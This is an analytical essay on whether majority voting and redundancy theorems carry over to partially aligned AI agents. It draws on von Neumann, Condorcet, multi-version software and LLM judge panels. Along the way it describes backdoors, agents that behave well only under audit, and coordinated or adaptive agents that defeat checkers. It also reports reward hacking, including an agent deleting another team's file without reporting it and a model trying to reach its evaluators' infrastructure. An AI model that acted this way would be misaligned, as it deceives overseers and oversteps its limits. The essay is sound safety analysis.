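# Can reliability amplification theorems extend to partially aligned agents?

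## What the theorems promise and what "partially aligned" can mean

An amplification theorem shows how to combine components with a modest guarantee into a system with a much stronger one. Engineers rely on such theorems to keep an aircraft's controls working when one of its computers fails, and machine-learning theorists use them to build an accurate predictor out of many poor ones. AI developers now run language models as agents, which take actions on a user's behalf and often work in groups. These agents sometimes act against the user's wishes. A partially aligned agent serves its user's aims only some of the time, on some inputs, or in some respects. It is an open question how many of the theorems about faulty circuits and weak predictors also hold for such agents.

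The simplest amplification is a majority vote among three components. Suppose each component answers a yes-or-no question and is wrong with probability ε, its error rate. Suppose also that the faults are independent, meaning that one component's error doesn't change the probability that another errs. The majority is wrong when at least two components are wrong. Exactly two are wrong with probability 3ε²(1 − ε), since there are three possible pairs, and all three are wrong with probability ε³. The sum is 3ε² − 2ε³. If ε is 1%, the majority is wrong 0.0298% of the time, or about once in 3,400 decisions, compared with once in 100 for a single component.

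The vote helps only if each component is right more often than not. At ε = 50% the formula gives 50% again, and at 60% it gives 64.8%, a higher error rate than a single component's. Within that limit, the mathematician John von Neumann extended the idea in the 1950s from single votes to whole computers made of unreliable parts.

Every theorem of this type has five ingredients: components, a promise about them, a rule for combining them, a part assumed to work correctly, and a conclusion. In the three-voter case, the rule is the majority vote and the conclusion is the formula. The promise is that the components' error rate is capped and their faults are independent. Independence matters more, because the ε² in the result comes from multiplying two components' failure probabilities, which gives the probability that both fail only if their failures are independent.

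The trusted part here is whatever counts the votes. If the counter errs 1% of the time, the whole system's error rate returns to roughly 1%. When the components are AI agents, the trusted part is often a person who reviews their work. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, warns in its list of open problems, *Computational Complexity Theory*, that human judges' biases are highly correlated over time and between judges. Adding more reviewers may therefore do little to make this part of the system more trustworthy.

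### Five readings of "partially aligned"

The phrase "partially aligned" has no standard definition, but a theorem needs one because its assumptions about the components must be exact. The phrase could mean at least five different things.

- Random lapses: each time someone starts the agent there is a small probability that this copy is bad, whatever the input. A coding assistant might delete a file it should have kept in one run out of a hundred, and do the same job properly when the user starts it afresh. The AI researcher Paul Christiano defined a mostly benign policy in roughly this way.
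- Bad inputs: the agent fails reliably on a small set of inputs and behaves well on all others. An assistant might give sound medical advice except about one drug, on which its training data contained a mistake. A backdoor, which is a modification that changes a model's behaviour on a particular trigger input, is a deliberate case.
- Mixed groups: some members of a group are good and others are not. A company might run a hundred agents from several suppliers, one of which has tampered with its product.
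- Partly shared aims: the agent pursues much of what the user wants and something else besides. Asked to choose among several equally good offers, it might always pick the one that benefits its developer. AISI describes a graver version, in which a system giving research advice selects solutions that are plausible but leave openings for later exploits.
- Conditional good behaviour: the agent behaves well until misbehaving pays. A bookkeeping agent might enter every payment honestly while an auditor checks all of them, and start diverting money once the auditor checks only one in fifty.

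Suppose an agent has an error rate of 1% and its user takes a majority vote among three copies. If the errors are random lapses, the vote reduces the rate to 0.03%. If they come from bad inputs, all three copies fail on the same 1% of inputs, so the rate stays at 1%.

A mixed group is harder to judge. If 1% of the agents in a large pool are always wrong and the rest are always right, three agents drawn at random have the same 0.03% chance of containing a bad majority, but the failures are distributed differently over time. Over a thousand decisions, a panel with random lapses has about a 26% chance of getting at least one wrong. A panel that the user draws once from the mixed pool and keeps has a 0.03% chance of getting all thousand wrong, and otherwise makes no mistakes. The expected number of bad decisions is about 0.3 in both cases, yet a user who can tolerate an occasional mistake but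 not a lasting takeover should greatly prefer the random lapses.

An error rate hardly describes the problem when an agent shares only some of our aims. None of its answers has to be wrong, and copies with the same side aim will all vote for the same option. If an agent behaves well only under some conditions, the 1% error rate applies only to the conditions under which it was measured. The same agent would have a different error rate under stricter or looser checking.

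### From independent faults to coordinated ones

A proof also depends on how the faults relate to one another. The possibilities range roughly from mild to severe, and the example of the three voters, each still wrong 1% of the time, shows how much each step matters.

If the three voters fail independently, the majority is wrong on 0.03% of questions, as already derived. Failures can also be correlated, meaning that they occur together more often than independence predicts, without anyone having planned it. If the three voters always fail on the same questions, the majority is wrong 1% of the time. Correlation can even make the majority less reliable than a single voter. Suppose failures always come in pairs, and each of the three possible pairs fails on a different 0.5% of questions. Each voter is still wrong on 1% of questions, but the majority is wrong on 1.5%. AISI sees a similar danger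 in the evidence that AI systems supply for their own claims, where many items may look independent but come from one source, making whoever counts them overconfident.

In a Byzantine fault, a component may behave in any way, including deliberately harmful ways. A fixed adversary decides in advance which components will fail and what they will output. Such an adversary would choose the pattern of paired failures because it does the most damage for a given error rate.

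An adaptive adversary chooses its next move after seeing what the system has done so far. Suppose two of the three voters each err at random on 1% of questions, while the third sees their answers before it votes. Exactly one of the first two is wrong on 1.98% of questions, and on those the third vote decides the outcome. If the third voter answers wrongly on about half of them and correctly everywhere else, its own error rate is also 1%. The majority then fails on 1.01% of questions, so it is no more reliable than a single voter, and comparing error rates would not reveal which voter is adaptive.

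In the most severe faults, several bad agents coordinate by sharing what they see and planning together. They can save their errors for the decisions that matter most, so limiting how often they fail does not limit how much harm they do.

This ranking is not perfectly strict. Theorems about independent faults allow any component to fail with some small probability, whereas theorems about Byzantine faults usually limit how many components are faulty. Neither guarantee implies the other, so a designer who switches from one kind of theorem to the other loses some protection as well as gaining some.

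AISI's alignment team describes the resulting gap in terms of learning theory, the mathematical study of when a system trained on examples will perform well on new ones. Theorems in this field usually guarantee success with probability 1 − ε, and the standard theory treats the remaining failures as random draws from the same distribution as the data. The team considers the worst case for safety to be a sufficiently advanced model that can strategically control where the failures occur. An error rate of one in a million is reassuring if the failure is equally likely to occur on any of a million routine requests, but much less so if the one failure is the model's answer when a developer asks whether it is safe to switch off the monitoring.

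### What measured rates reveal about present agents

Current agents are partially aligned at least in the sense that they sometimes cheat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, includes a benchmark of reward hacking, which means satisfying the measure of success without properly doing the job. The benchmark covers 20 models and scores each by the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. The worst results were 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one example, an agent assigned to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using,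 and finished without filing a report. The estimates are rough. For example, Claude Opus 5.5's score of 4.1% has a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%.

If a cheating run counts as a wrong vote, the three-voter formula would lower GPT-6.2 Astra's cheating rate from 0.8% to about 0.02% and raise Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 62.8% to 68.8%. Both calculations assume that lapses are random, which an average rate cannot confirm. An agent would match Gemini 4 Neon's 8.0% if it cheated in 8% of runs in every scenario, or if it cheated every time in two of the 25 scenarios and never in the other 23. Three-way voting would cut the first agent's rate to 1.8% but leave the second's at 8%. Results for each scenario would distinguish the two cases.

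Whether a model cheats seems to depend heavily on the task. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at tasks in an early version of a test called MirrorCode. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model in its analysis tried to cheat some of the time in the hacking exercises AISI uses to measure cyber capabilities. In one of the starkest cases, an accidental misconfiguration had made the exercise impossible to solve, and the model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own evaluation infrastructure. A single incident proves little, but it is what one would expect if impossible tasks were among the bad inputs.

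We also can't tell from a count of cheating why the models cheated. AISI counts an action as cheating if it is out of scope or against the rules and serves as a shortcut to the goal, whether or not the model intended to deceive. When the researchers asked models about their cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time, possibly because some had misunderstood what the rules allowed. A single cheating rate can therefore include both misread instructions and something closer to a conflicting aim. AISI adds that the consequences could become more serious even if the rate stays the same, because a more capable model may find ways to cheat that are more damaging and harder to detect.

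Running the same task many times can separate some of the readings. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, put the same questions to models at least 30 times each and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the tendency to settle on a particular wrong answer, and variance is the tendency to scatter among answers. The share of error that comes from variance is 0 when every mistake is consistent and 1 when every mistake is inconsistent. Bad inputs show up as bias and random lapses as variance. Variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned longer and took more actions. In the Qwen3 family, the larger models' mistakes were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

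That is mildly encouraging for voting on long tasks, because a fresh attempt can often repair an inconsistent failure, but the right answer must still be the most common one. The models date from 2025, and the proportions may have changed since. More fundamentally, bias can be defined only against a known target, which most tasks where partly shared aims would matter don't have. An agent that behaves well whenever it is being tested would also pass all 30 repetitions.

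Measurements on isolated agents can also mislead because agents influence each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated most of the time after seeing a teammate cheat, and 94% of the time when the record showed that the teammate's cheat had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, against 2% of the others. Putting a lone agent's error rate into the three-voter formula would therefore be wrong if the voters read each other's work, because the rate would be too low and their faults would not be independent.

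## Voting and redundancy when failures are independent

The formula 3ε² − 2ε³ for three voters holds only if the vote counter never errs. Von Neumann (1952) dropped that condition in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, a set of lectures published in 1956. He modeled circuits as networks of gates, each of which takes in a few yes-or-no signals and puts out one. Every gate, including any that counts votes, puts out the wrong signal with probability ε. He assumed that each gate fails independently of the other gates and of the state of the network. He called dependent failures "a good deal more realistic" but set them aside.

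Without correction, errors accumulate as a computation gets longer. One of von Neumann's examples is a loop that stores a single bit by passing it repeatedly through the same gate. Each pass multiplies the difference between the bit's probability of being right and its probability of being wrong by 1 − 2ε, where ε is the probability that the gate makes an error. If ε is 1%, a bit that starts out right has only about a 57% probability of being right after 100 passes, and almost exactly 50% after 500.

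### Restoring the signal at every layer

Von Neumann's remedy is to run three copies of the computation and let a majority gate combine their outputs. Suppose each copy is wrong with probability p. If the copies fail independently, at least two of them are wrong with probability 3p² − 2p³. The majority gate can also fail. Its output is wrong if most of the copies are wrong and the gate works, or if most of them are right and the gate fails. Adding the two probabilities gives the error after one round of voting:

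p → ε + (1 − 2ε)(3p² − 2p³)

Three such voted outputs can then feed another majority gate, and so on. With ε at 1% and copies that start out wrong 10% of the time, the error falls to 3.7% after one layer, then to 1.4%, 1.06% and 1.03%, where it stays. The error never reaches zero, because the last gate always adds its own. For small ε, it settles at about ε + 3ε². Voting therefore keeps a long computation almost as reliable as a single gate, but not more reliable.

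With ε at 20% the same procedure makes things worse. The error climbs from 10% to 21.7%, 27.2% and 30.9%, and eventually approaches 50%. To find where the behaviour changes, write p as ½ − d, so that d is the margin over a coin toss. The recursion then becomes

d → (1 − 2ε)(1.5d − 2d³)

When ε is 1/6, the first factor is 2/3 and the new margin is d − (4/3)d³, which is always smaller than d. The margin shrinks faster when ε is larger. When ε is below 1/6, a small margin grows until it reaches the resting point. Three-input majority gates can therefore preserve a signal indefinitely only if each gate fails with probability below 1/6.

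As in the simple three-way vote, the p² term depends on independence. Without independence, von Neumann could guarantee only an output error probability of at most ε + 3p. That bound is larger than p, so it grows with each layer and the proof fails.

To keep the copies independent, each of the three inputs to a majority gate must come from its own set of gates, and each of those needs its own inputs, so the number of gates roughly triples with every step of the computation. Von Neumann calculated that a computation 160 steps deep would need about 2 × 10⁷⁶ times as many gates, which he compared to the number of electrons in the universe. The basic construction also needs ε below 0.73%, because a gate that computes something new has inputs that may correctly differ, so it can't fix errors in them by voting. Adding rounds of voting between the computing steps raises this limit, but this method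 can't raise it above 1/6.

He therefore proposed multiplexing, a scheme that needs fewer components and replaces each wire with a bundle of wires. A bundle counts as a yes if at least 93% of its wires carry a yes, and as a no if at most 7% do. With ε at 0.5%, the chance that one operation on bundles malfunctions falls from about 3% with 1,000 wires per bundle to less than one in a billion with 10,000. The chance can fall far below ε because no single gate determines the output.

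Multiplexing works only if the wires are repeatedly shuffled. A majority gate in this scheme sends its output down three wires, which all carry the same error if the gate has failed. If those three wires were the inputs to the next gate, its majority vote would pass the error on. Von Neumann warned that without shuffling, a machine could retain and perpetuate its errors. Three AI agents that each build on the same earlier draft are in a similar position, since they can all inherit its errors.

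### How firm the limit is

Von Neumann showed that his method fails when the gate error rate ε reaches 1/6, which left open whether a different circuit could do better. Pippenger (1988), in *Reliable computation by formulas in the presence of noise*, gave the first proof that some error rate below one half is too high. The proof applies only to formulas, which are circuits in which each gate's output goes to only one other gate, and its limit for three-input gates was 1/3. Hajek and Weller (1991), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas*, proved that the exact limit for these gates is 1/6. Formulas of three-input gates can compute every yes-or-no function reliably if ε is below 1/6, and cannot if it is 1/6 or more. "Reliably" here means that the answer is right more often than not by a fixed margin. Evans and Schulman (2003), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise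 of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation*, extended the result to gates with any odd number of inputs. The limit is 23.3% for five inputs and 27.1% for seven.

Circuits that reuse a gate's output are harder to analyse. *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (Sun, 2025) works through an information-based argument. A gate that errs with probability ε passes on at most a fraction (1 − 2ε)² of the information about its input. If three times that fraction is 1 or less, extra paths through the circuit can't make up for the loss. This rules out reliable computation with three-input gates once ε reaches about 21%, a weaker limit than 1/6 (about 17%).

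The proof that 1/6 is achievable assumes that every gate fails with exactly the same known probability ε, a condition that matters for AI agents. This lets the designer work out how often each wire is wrong. Hajek and Weller call such gates "reliably unreliable". If gates may also fail less often than ε, the known guarantee for three-input formulas covers only values of ε below 8.4%.

Unger (2010), in *Better gates can make fault-tolerant computation impossible*, proved that making gates more reliable can prevent reliable computation. For gates with two inputs, the highest tolerable error rate is about 8.9%, as Evans and Pippenger (1998) established for one standard type of gate in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas*. Unger considered an adversary who can only improve gates, by setting each one's error rate either to zero or to a fixed value slightly below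 that limit. This adversary can prevent formulas from computing almost any function reliably. Some fault tolerance remains at lower error rates, even against stronger adversaries. Still, "wrong at most 5% of the time" is a weaker guarantee than "wrong exactly 5% of the time", and tests of AI agents provide at best the weaker one, because a measured error rate always has a margin of error.

### Large votes with a reliable counter

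Most systems in which AI agents vote use ordinary software to count the votes. This software hardly ever errs, so the limit of 1/6 no longer applies. Each voter only has to be right more than half the time, and the error can then fall towards zero as more voters are added.

Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, describes how majority voting affects reliability when voters err independently. Suppose an odd number of voters choose between two answers, one of them correct, and each voter is right with the same probability. If that probability is above one half, the majority is right more often than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the number of voters grows. If the probability is below one half, the majority becomes almost certain to be wrong as the number of voters grows.

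Evans and Schulman prove that the majority does at least as well as one voter. With five voters who each err with probability ε, the outcome in which only three particular voters are wrong has probability ε³(1 − ε)². Its mirror image, in which those three are right and the other two are wrong, has probability ε²(1 − ε)³. If we know that one of the two happened, the majority is wrong with probability exactly ε. That probability is smaller when the vote is more lopsided, so the majority's error rate is at most ε for every possible split. The proof uses independence to write the probability of each pattern of votes as a product.

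The same comparison shows how much to trust a particular result. If the two answers are equally plausible beforehand and one wins by m votes, the chance that it is wrong is

1 / (1 + ((1 − ε)/ε)^m)

With ε at 10%, the majority answer has a 10% chance of being wrong if it leads by one vote, 0.14% if it leads by three, and 0.002% if it leads by five. Under these assumptions, the chance of error depends only on the lead, so a result of 3 to 0 is exactly as trustworthy as one of 51 to 48.

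For a fixed number of voters n, the probability that the majority is wrong is at most

(2√(ε(1 − ε)))ⁿ

To derive this, we give each voter a score of √((1 − ε)/ε) if the vote is wrong and the reciprocal if it is right. The expected score is 2√(ε(1 − ε)). Whenever the majority is wrong, the product of all the scores is greater than 1, so the probability of a wrong majority can't exceed the product's expected value. For independent voters, the expected value of the product is the product of the expected values, which gives the bound. If ε is 10%, the bound is 0.6ⁿ, or about one in 46,000 for 21 voters. Less accurate voters need much larger panels. If ε is 40%, the bound is still about 13% with 101 voters and falls to roughly one in a billion with 1,001.

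If the voters are not independent, that last multiplication is invalid. The average share of wrong votes is still ε, so more than half the votes are wrong at most 2ε of the time. This bound is twice the error rate of a single voter, and adding more voters doesn't improve it.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes MAKER, a system that uses these formulas with language models. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Twenty disks require at least 1,048,575 moves. In earlier experiments, language models had managed five or six disks before their success rate collapsed.

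MAKER gives each move to a fresh agent. The agent sees the rules, a strategy that always works, the previous move and the current position, and replies with the next move and the position that results. The system collects replies for the same move until one answer leads every other by k votes, then passes the winning position on to the next agent. Let p now stand for the probability that a single reply is correct. In the worst case all the wrong replies agree with each other, and the correct answer wins with probability

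1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

This is the formula for a lead of k votes. The chance of a perfect run is this number raised to the power of the number of steps. For p = 0.99 and 1,048,575 steps, it gives:

| Required lead (k) | Expected number of wrong moves | Chance of a perfect run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 10,500 | practically zero |
| 2 | 107 | practically zero |
| 3 | 1.08 | 34% |
| 4 | 0.011 | 99% |

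Each extra vote in the required lead k divides the expected number of wrong moves by about 99. A task 99 times as long therefore needs a lead only one vote larger, so k grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. For a lead of four, the system needs only about four replies per move.

Meyerson and colleagues ran the full puzzle with GPT-4.1 mini, a small model whose error rate on ordinary replies was around one in a thousand. At that rate, a lead of three votes is enough, and the system completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

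The formula needs p to be above one half on every step, so a high average isn't enough. If the model gave the right reply only 40% of the time in one position, and the same wrong reply otherwise, a lead of four would select the right move 16% of the time, and a lead of eight 4% of the time. One such position would probably ruin the run, and more voting would make this more likely.

To check for shared errors, the researchers ran the model twice on the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps. No step went wrong both times. This is good evidence that most errors were random, but the test could easily have missed a few steps that the model reliably gets wrong. If one step in 100,000 were like this, a sample of 10,000 would miss all of them about 90% of the time, while the full puzzle would contain about ten.

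The full run produced some shared errors. If errors were independent and occurred at a uniform rate, the first two votes should both have been wrong on no more than one or two steps. The number was much higher when the system accepted very long replies and repaired badly formatted ones. The researchers had expected excessive length and bad formatting to be signs of confusion, and the error rate did jump to around 10% beyond about 700 tokens (word fragments). MAKER therefore discards any reply that is malformed or longer than 750 tokens and asks again. Few replies were that long, so the rule barely changed the average error rate. It mainly reduced the number of steps on which both votes were wrong.

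One step, move 10,241, was still difficult after filtering. It took 18 votes because many replies misread which disk was on top of a peg. The published examples of wrong replies contain the same illegal move but give different resulting positions. MAKER counts two replies as the same only if they match exactly, so it counted these as different answers. This split the votes for the illegal move and made it easier for the correct move to pull ahead.

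The puzzle suits the method unusually well because the strategy is supplied in advance, each step has one correct answer, and ordinary code can compare the replies. For open-ended tasks, Meyerson and colleagues suggest that a language model could decide whether two answers mean the same thing. That would make the counter unreliable again, so von Neumann's floor would return and the system could not be much more accurate than the model that compares the answers.

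### Voting on whether an answer is acceptable

Many tasks have thousands of good answers, so independent replies rarely match. Agents can instead vote on whether to accept a given answer. In *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, Watts and Sokol (2026) have one model generate an answer and several copies of a model check it separately. If too few checkers approve, the generator starts again.

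Two experiments tested this method. In the first, a user insisted on a wrong solution to a mathematics problem, and GPT-4o mini gave a wrong answer in 62 of 100 attempts. In the second, a customer tried to trick a service assistant built on GPT-3.5 into revealing a password, and succeeded in 11 of 50 attempts (22%). Requiring approval from four of six checkers reduced the failure rate among accepted answers to 15.6% in the first task and 3.2% in the second. In the first task, each accepted answer cost 6.6 times as much as it did without checkers.

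The paper predicts failure rates of 15.5% and 2.2% from the checkers' average approval rates. Its formula gives these numbers if three approvals are enough to accept an answer, but it gives 3.7% and 0.35% if four are required. The experiment may therefore have accepted answers with only three approvals, in which case requiring four might do better than the reported results.

Average approval rates also hide differences between bad answers. In the mathematics task, checkers approved 73% of the good answers and 21% of the bad ones, but the more convincing bad answers are the ones that get through. When Watts and Sokol gave each sampled answer its own approval rate, the estimated resources needed to reach one failure in a trillion rose from 50 to 109 times those used without checkers. For the password task, they rose from 41 to 160 times.

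They also prove that the failure rate can fall exponentially as more checkers are added. The theorem assumes that the answer with the highest approval rate is safe. Suppose each checker approves the best safe answer with probability 90% and no unsafe answer with probability above 80%. If the system requires 85% approval, a large panel will nearly always approve the best safe answer and reject any unsafe one. The proof uses independence here to get an exponential bound like the one for majority votes. The generator can produce unsafe answers more often than safe ones, because the checkers can filter them out.

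Even when checkers vote independently, adding more of them can raise the share of accepted answers that are unsafe if each checker is more likely to approve an unsafe answer than a safe one. Suppose each checker approves safe answers with probability 90%, while one answer in a thousand is unsafe and wins each checker's approval with probability 99%. Requiring 20 checkers to agree unanimously raises the unsafe share of accepted answers from 0.1% to 0.7%, and requiring 50 raises it to about 10%.

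A generator that searches for the most persuasive bad answer undermines this condition. It might draft thousands of bad answers and submit the one that a copy of the checker rates highest, or training might have rewarded it for winning approval. A bad answer with the average approval rate of 21% gets four approvals out of six less than 2% of the time, whereas one with a 99% approval rate gets them almost always. The generator needs to find only one such answer, which it can then submit every time.

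Watts and Sokol acknowledge that nobody can fully guarantee the condition when there are so many possible answers. Tests on ordinary outputs don't show whether it holds either, because they measure how convincing a typical bad answer is, while the theorem depends on the most convincing one the generator can find.

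## What happens when copies and models fail together

MAKER completed a million moves because its model's errors on separate attempts were nearly independent. When voters tend to be wrong on the same questions, each extra vote adds less accuracy than the one before.

Suppose N voters each give the right answer with probability p, and score each vote 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The variance of one score, a measure of how much it scatters around its average, is p(1 − p). Let ρ be the correlation between any two voters' scores. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. The variance of the total score is the sum of N single variances and N(N − 1) shared terms, one for each ordered pair of voters. Each shared term equals ρp(1 − p). Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average vote:

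p(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

Without correlation this is p(1 − p)/N, which shrinks towards zero as the panel grows. With any positive correlation it levels off at ρp(1 − p), and further votes hardly reduce it. Comparing the two cases gives the effective number of votes, which is the number of independent voters whose average would scatter just as much:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

The effective number of independent voters never exceeds 1/ρ. If ρ is 0.1, the limit is ten, so ten voters count as 5.3 independent ones and a hundred count as 9.2.

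Condorcet's theorem requires the variance to vanish, because only then does the share of right votes in a large panel settle at p on every question. Otherwise, the majority's error rate depends on how many questions most voters get wrong, which the correlation alone doesn't determine. For example, voters can be right 90% of the time with a correlation of 0.11 in at least two ways. If every voter is certain to be right on half the questions and has an 80% chance on each of the rest, a large panel's majority is almost always right. If each voter instead has a 92% chance on most questions but only a 40% chance on one in 26, a large panel's majority gets 3.8% of questions wrong.

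### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Software engineers faced this problem when they tried to make programs fault-tolerant. Several teams would each write a program to the same specification without talking to each other, and a computer would run all the versions and take the majority result. The engineers hoped that versions written separately would fail independently. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed why separately written versions generally don't fail independently.

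Their model gives every input x a difficulty θ(x), the share of all the programmers who might have done the job whose program would fail on x. If two programmers are chosen independently, both of their programs fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

chance that both fail = (average θ)² + variance of θ

If the programs failed independently, the probability of their failing together would be the squared average. The variance is positive whenever some inputs are harder than others, so the programs then fail together more often than they would if they were independent, even if nobody copies anyone else's mistake.

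The effect can be large even when the correlation looks negligible. In one of the paper's hypothetical examples, 98.98% of inputs cause no program to fail, and 10% of programmers get the hardest inputs wrong. An average program fails on about one input in 5,000, and the correlation between two programs' failures is only 0.03. A designer who assumed independence would use five versions to push the failure rate below one in a billion, but would need seventeen under the model.

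Extra versions can also do harm. If more than half of the programmers would fail on an input, almost every large panel will too, so a panel's failure rate approaches the share of such inputs as the panel grows. In another example, seven versions do better than any other number. Eckhardt and Lee prove that voting is at least as good as a single version, on average, if there is no input on which more than half of the programmers would fail, but an average failure rate below one half doesn't guarantee this.

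The model fits copies of a language model well if we read θ(x) as the chance that a fresh run fails on input x. Each run is sampled separately, so the runs are independent once the input is fixed. With random lapses, θ has the same small value on every input, while with bad inputs, θ is 1 on a few inputs and 0 on the rest. Later work extended the model to programs that change over time. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each version more reliable but may also make the versions less diverse.

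Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* reported the first rigorous test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were not allowed to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more tests and checked the results against another program that had already passed several million.

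The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed in just under 1% of tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if they failed independently. On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once.

In the published counts, an average program failed on 702 tests in a million. If three programs picked at random had voted, at least two of them would have failed on about 37 tests in a million, compared with about one if their failures had been independent. Voting would have reduced failures roughly nineteenfold, which is valuable but much less than independence predicts.

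About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results once the computer rounds the numbers. The shared faults all involved programs from both universities. Knight and Leveson caution that their result concerns one application. The programs were also short, at about 1,000 lines or less.

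### A panel of nine judges

Developers often use language models to grade the work of other models, and some use a panel of different models in the hope that their mistakes will cancel out. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority verdict of 100 people served as the right answer.

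The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. By the formula above, nine such judges are equivalent to 2.18 independent votes, and no number of similar judges could exceed about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of the items, barely more than the best single judge at 71.8%. Kohli also simulated judges with the same individual error patterns but independent votes, and they reached about 94%.

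Unanimous verdicts were much less trustworthy than they would be if the judges made errors independently. The nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with an expected number of less than one for independent judges.

Changing the wording of the question or the randomness of the answers made little difference. Letting the judges reason in writing before answering raised the average correlation to 0.456. On three other sets of questions, one of which asked which of two chatbot replies was better, the panel was worth 2.0 to 2.5 votes, and the best single judge beat it by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points. Kohli also tried weighting some judges' votes more than others', but the consistently effective methods closed at most 11% of the gap to independence.

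Some of these shared errors may be defensible minority readings, since the items come from a collection that researchers built to study how people disagree. But even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.67 votes.

Kohli estimates that shared difficulty accounts for only 6.8% of the panel's shortfall. This low figure does not rule out Eckhardt and Lee's explanation, because it measures difficulty by how much people disagreed about an item. An item can be easy for people and hard for nearly all language models, and such items would produce the pattern in Eckhardt and Lee's model.

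### Questions that every model gets wrong

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measures the co-failure rate β, the share of questions that every model in a group gets wrong. Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 330 competition mathematics problems. All 67 models were wrong on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%. Because that count is small, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 3.0% to 8.1%.

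The co-failure rate β limits every system that outputs one of its members' answers. Examples are a majority vote, a router, which picks one model for each question, and a cascade, which starts with a cheap model and turns to a stronger one if the first answer seems uncertain. When every member is wrong, the system can only choose a wrong answer, so its accuracy can't exceed 1 − β, which is 94.8% here. The best single model scored 83.6%, leaving at most 11.2 points to gain. A system that builds a new answer, perhaps by combining sound steps from two failed solutions, can exceed this limit.

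Coming close to the limit requires knowing which model to trust on each question. Chen tried four routers with 15 models on a different set of questions. The best captured 9% of the possible gain, and the margin of error included zero.

Pairwise data can't determine β for three or more models, though people who combine models usually look at the average correlation between pairs. The table describes two imaginary groups of three models. In both groups, each model is wrong on 10% of questions and each pair is wrong together on 4%, so the pairwise correlation is 0.33.

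| Models wrong on the same question | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 78% |
| Exactly one | 6% | 18% |
| Exactly two | 12% | 0% |
| All three | 0% | 4% |

In group A, β is zero, so a perfect router would never err, but a majority vote is wrong on 12% of questions, more than a single model. In group B, β is 4%, and a majority vote is wrong only on those 4% of questions. The pairwise figures are the same for both groups.

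Predicting β from pairwise data requires an assumption about how errors combine in larger groups. A common one is that each model has a hidden score on each question and fails if the score is too low. Part of the score is shared with the other models and part is the model's own, and both parts follow a bell curve. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, proved that if all pairs of hidden scores are equally correlated, the error of a growing group approaches a floor above zero, even if the votes are combined in the best possible way. This is because the models' own parts average out in a large group but the shared part remains. For models that are right 90% of the time, with a correlation of 0.5 between their hidden scores, the floor is about 3.5%.

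The same assumption implies that β should fall towards zero as the group grows, because some model will eventually do well even on a very hard question. For Chen's 67 models, the predicted β is 2.1%. The observed rate was about 2.5 times as high (90% interval 1.7 to 3.4). Fitting every pair's correlation separately raised the prediction only to 2.3%. The gap between the observed and predicted rates was absent in groups of two and grew steadily with group size.

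Chen's explanation is that a small share of questions defeats every model at once. If that share is π, and each of m models otherwise errs independently with probability a, then

β = π + (1 − π)aᵐ

The second term vanishes as models are added, but β never falls below π.

Faulty grading could produce the same pattern. Software marked the mathematics answers by comparing them with a key, and a mistake in the key would count against all 67 models. A separate test on hard programming problems, which Chen graded by running the code, makes it less likely that grading errors explain the whole pattern. All 18 models in that test failed the same 5 of the 63 problems.

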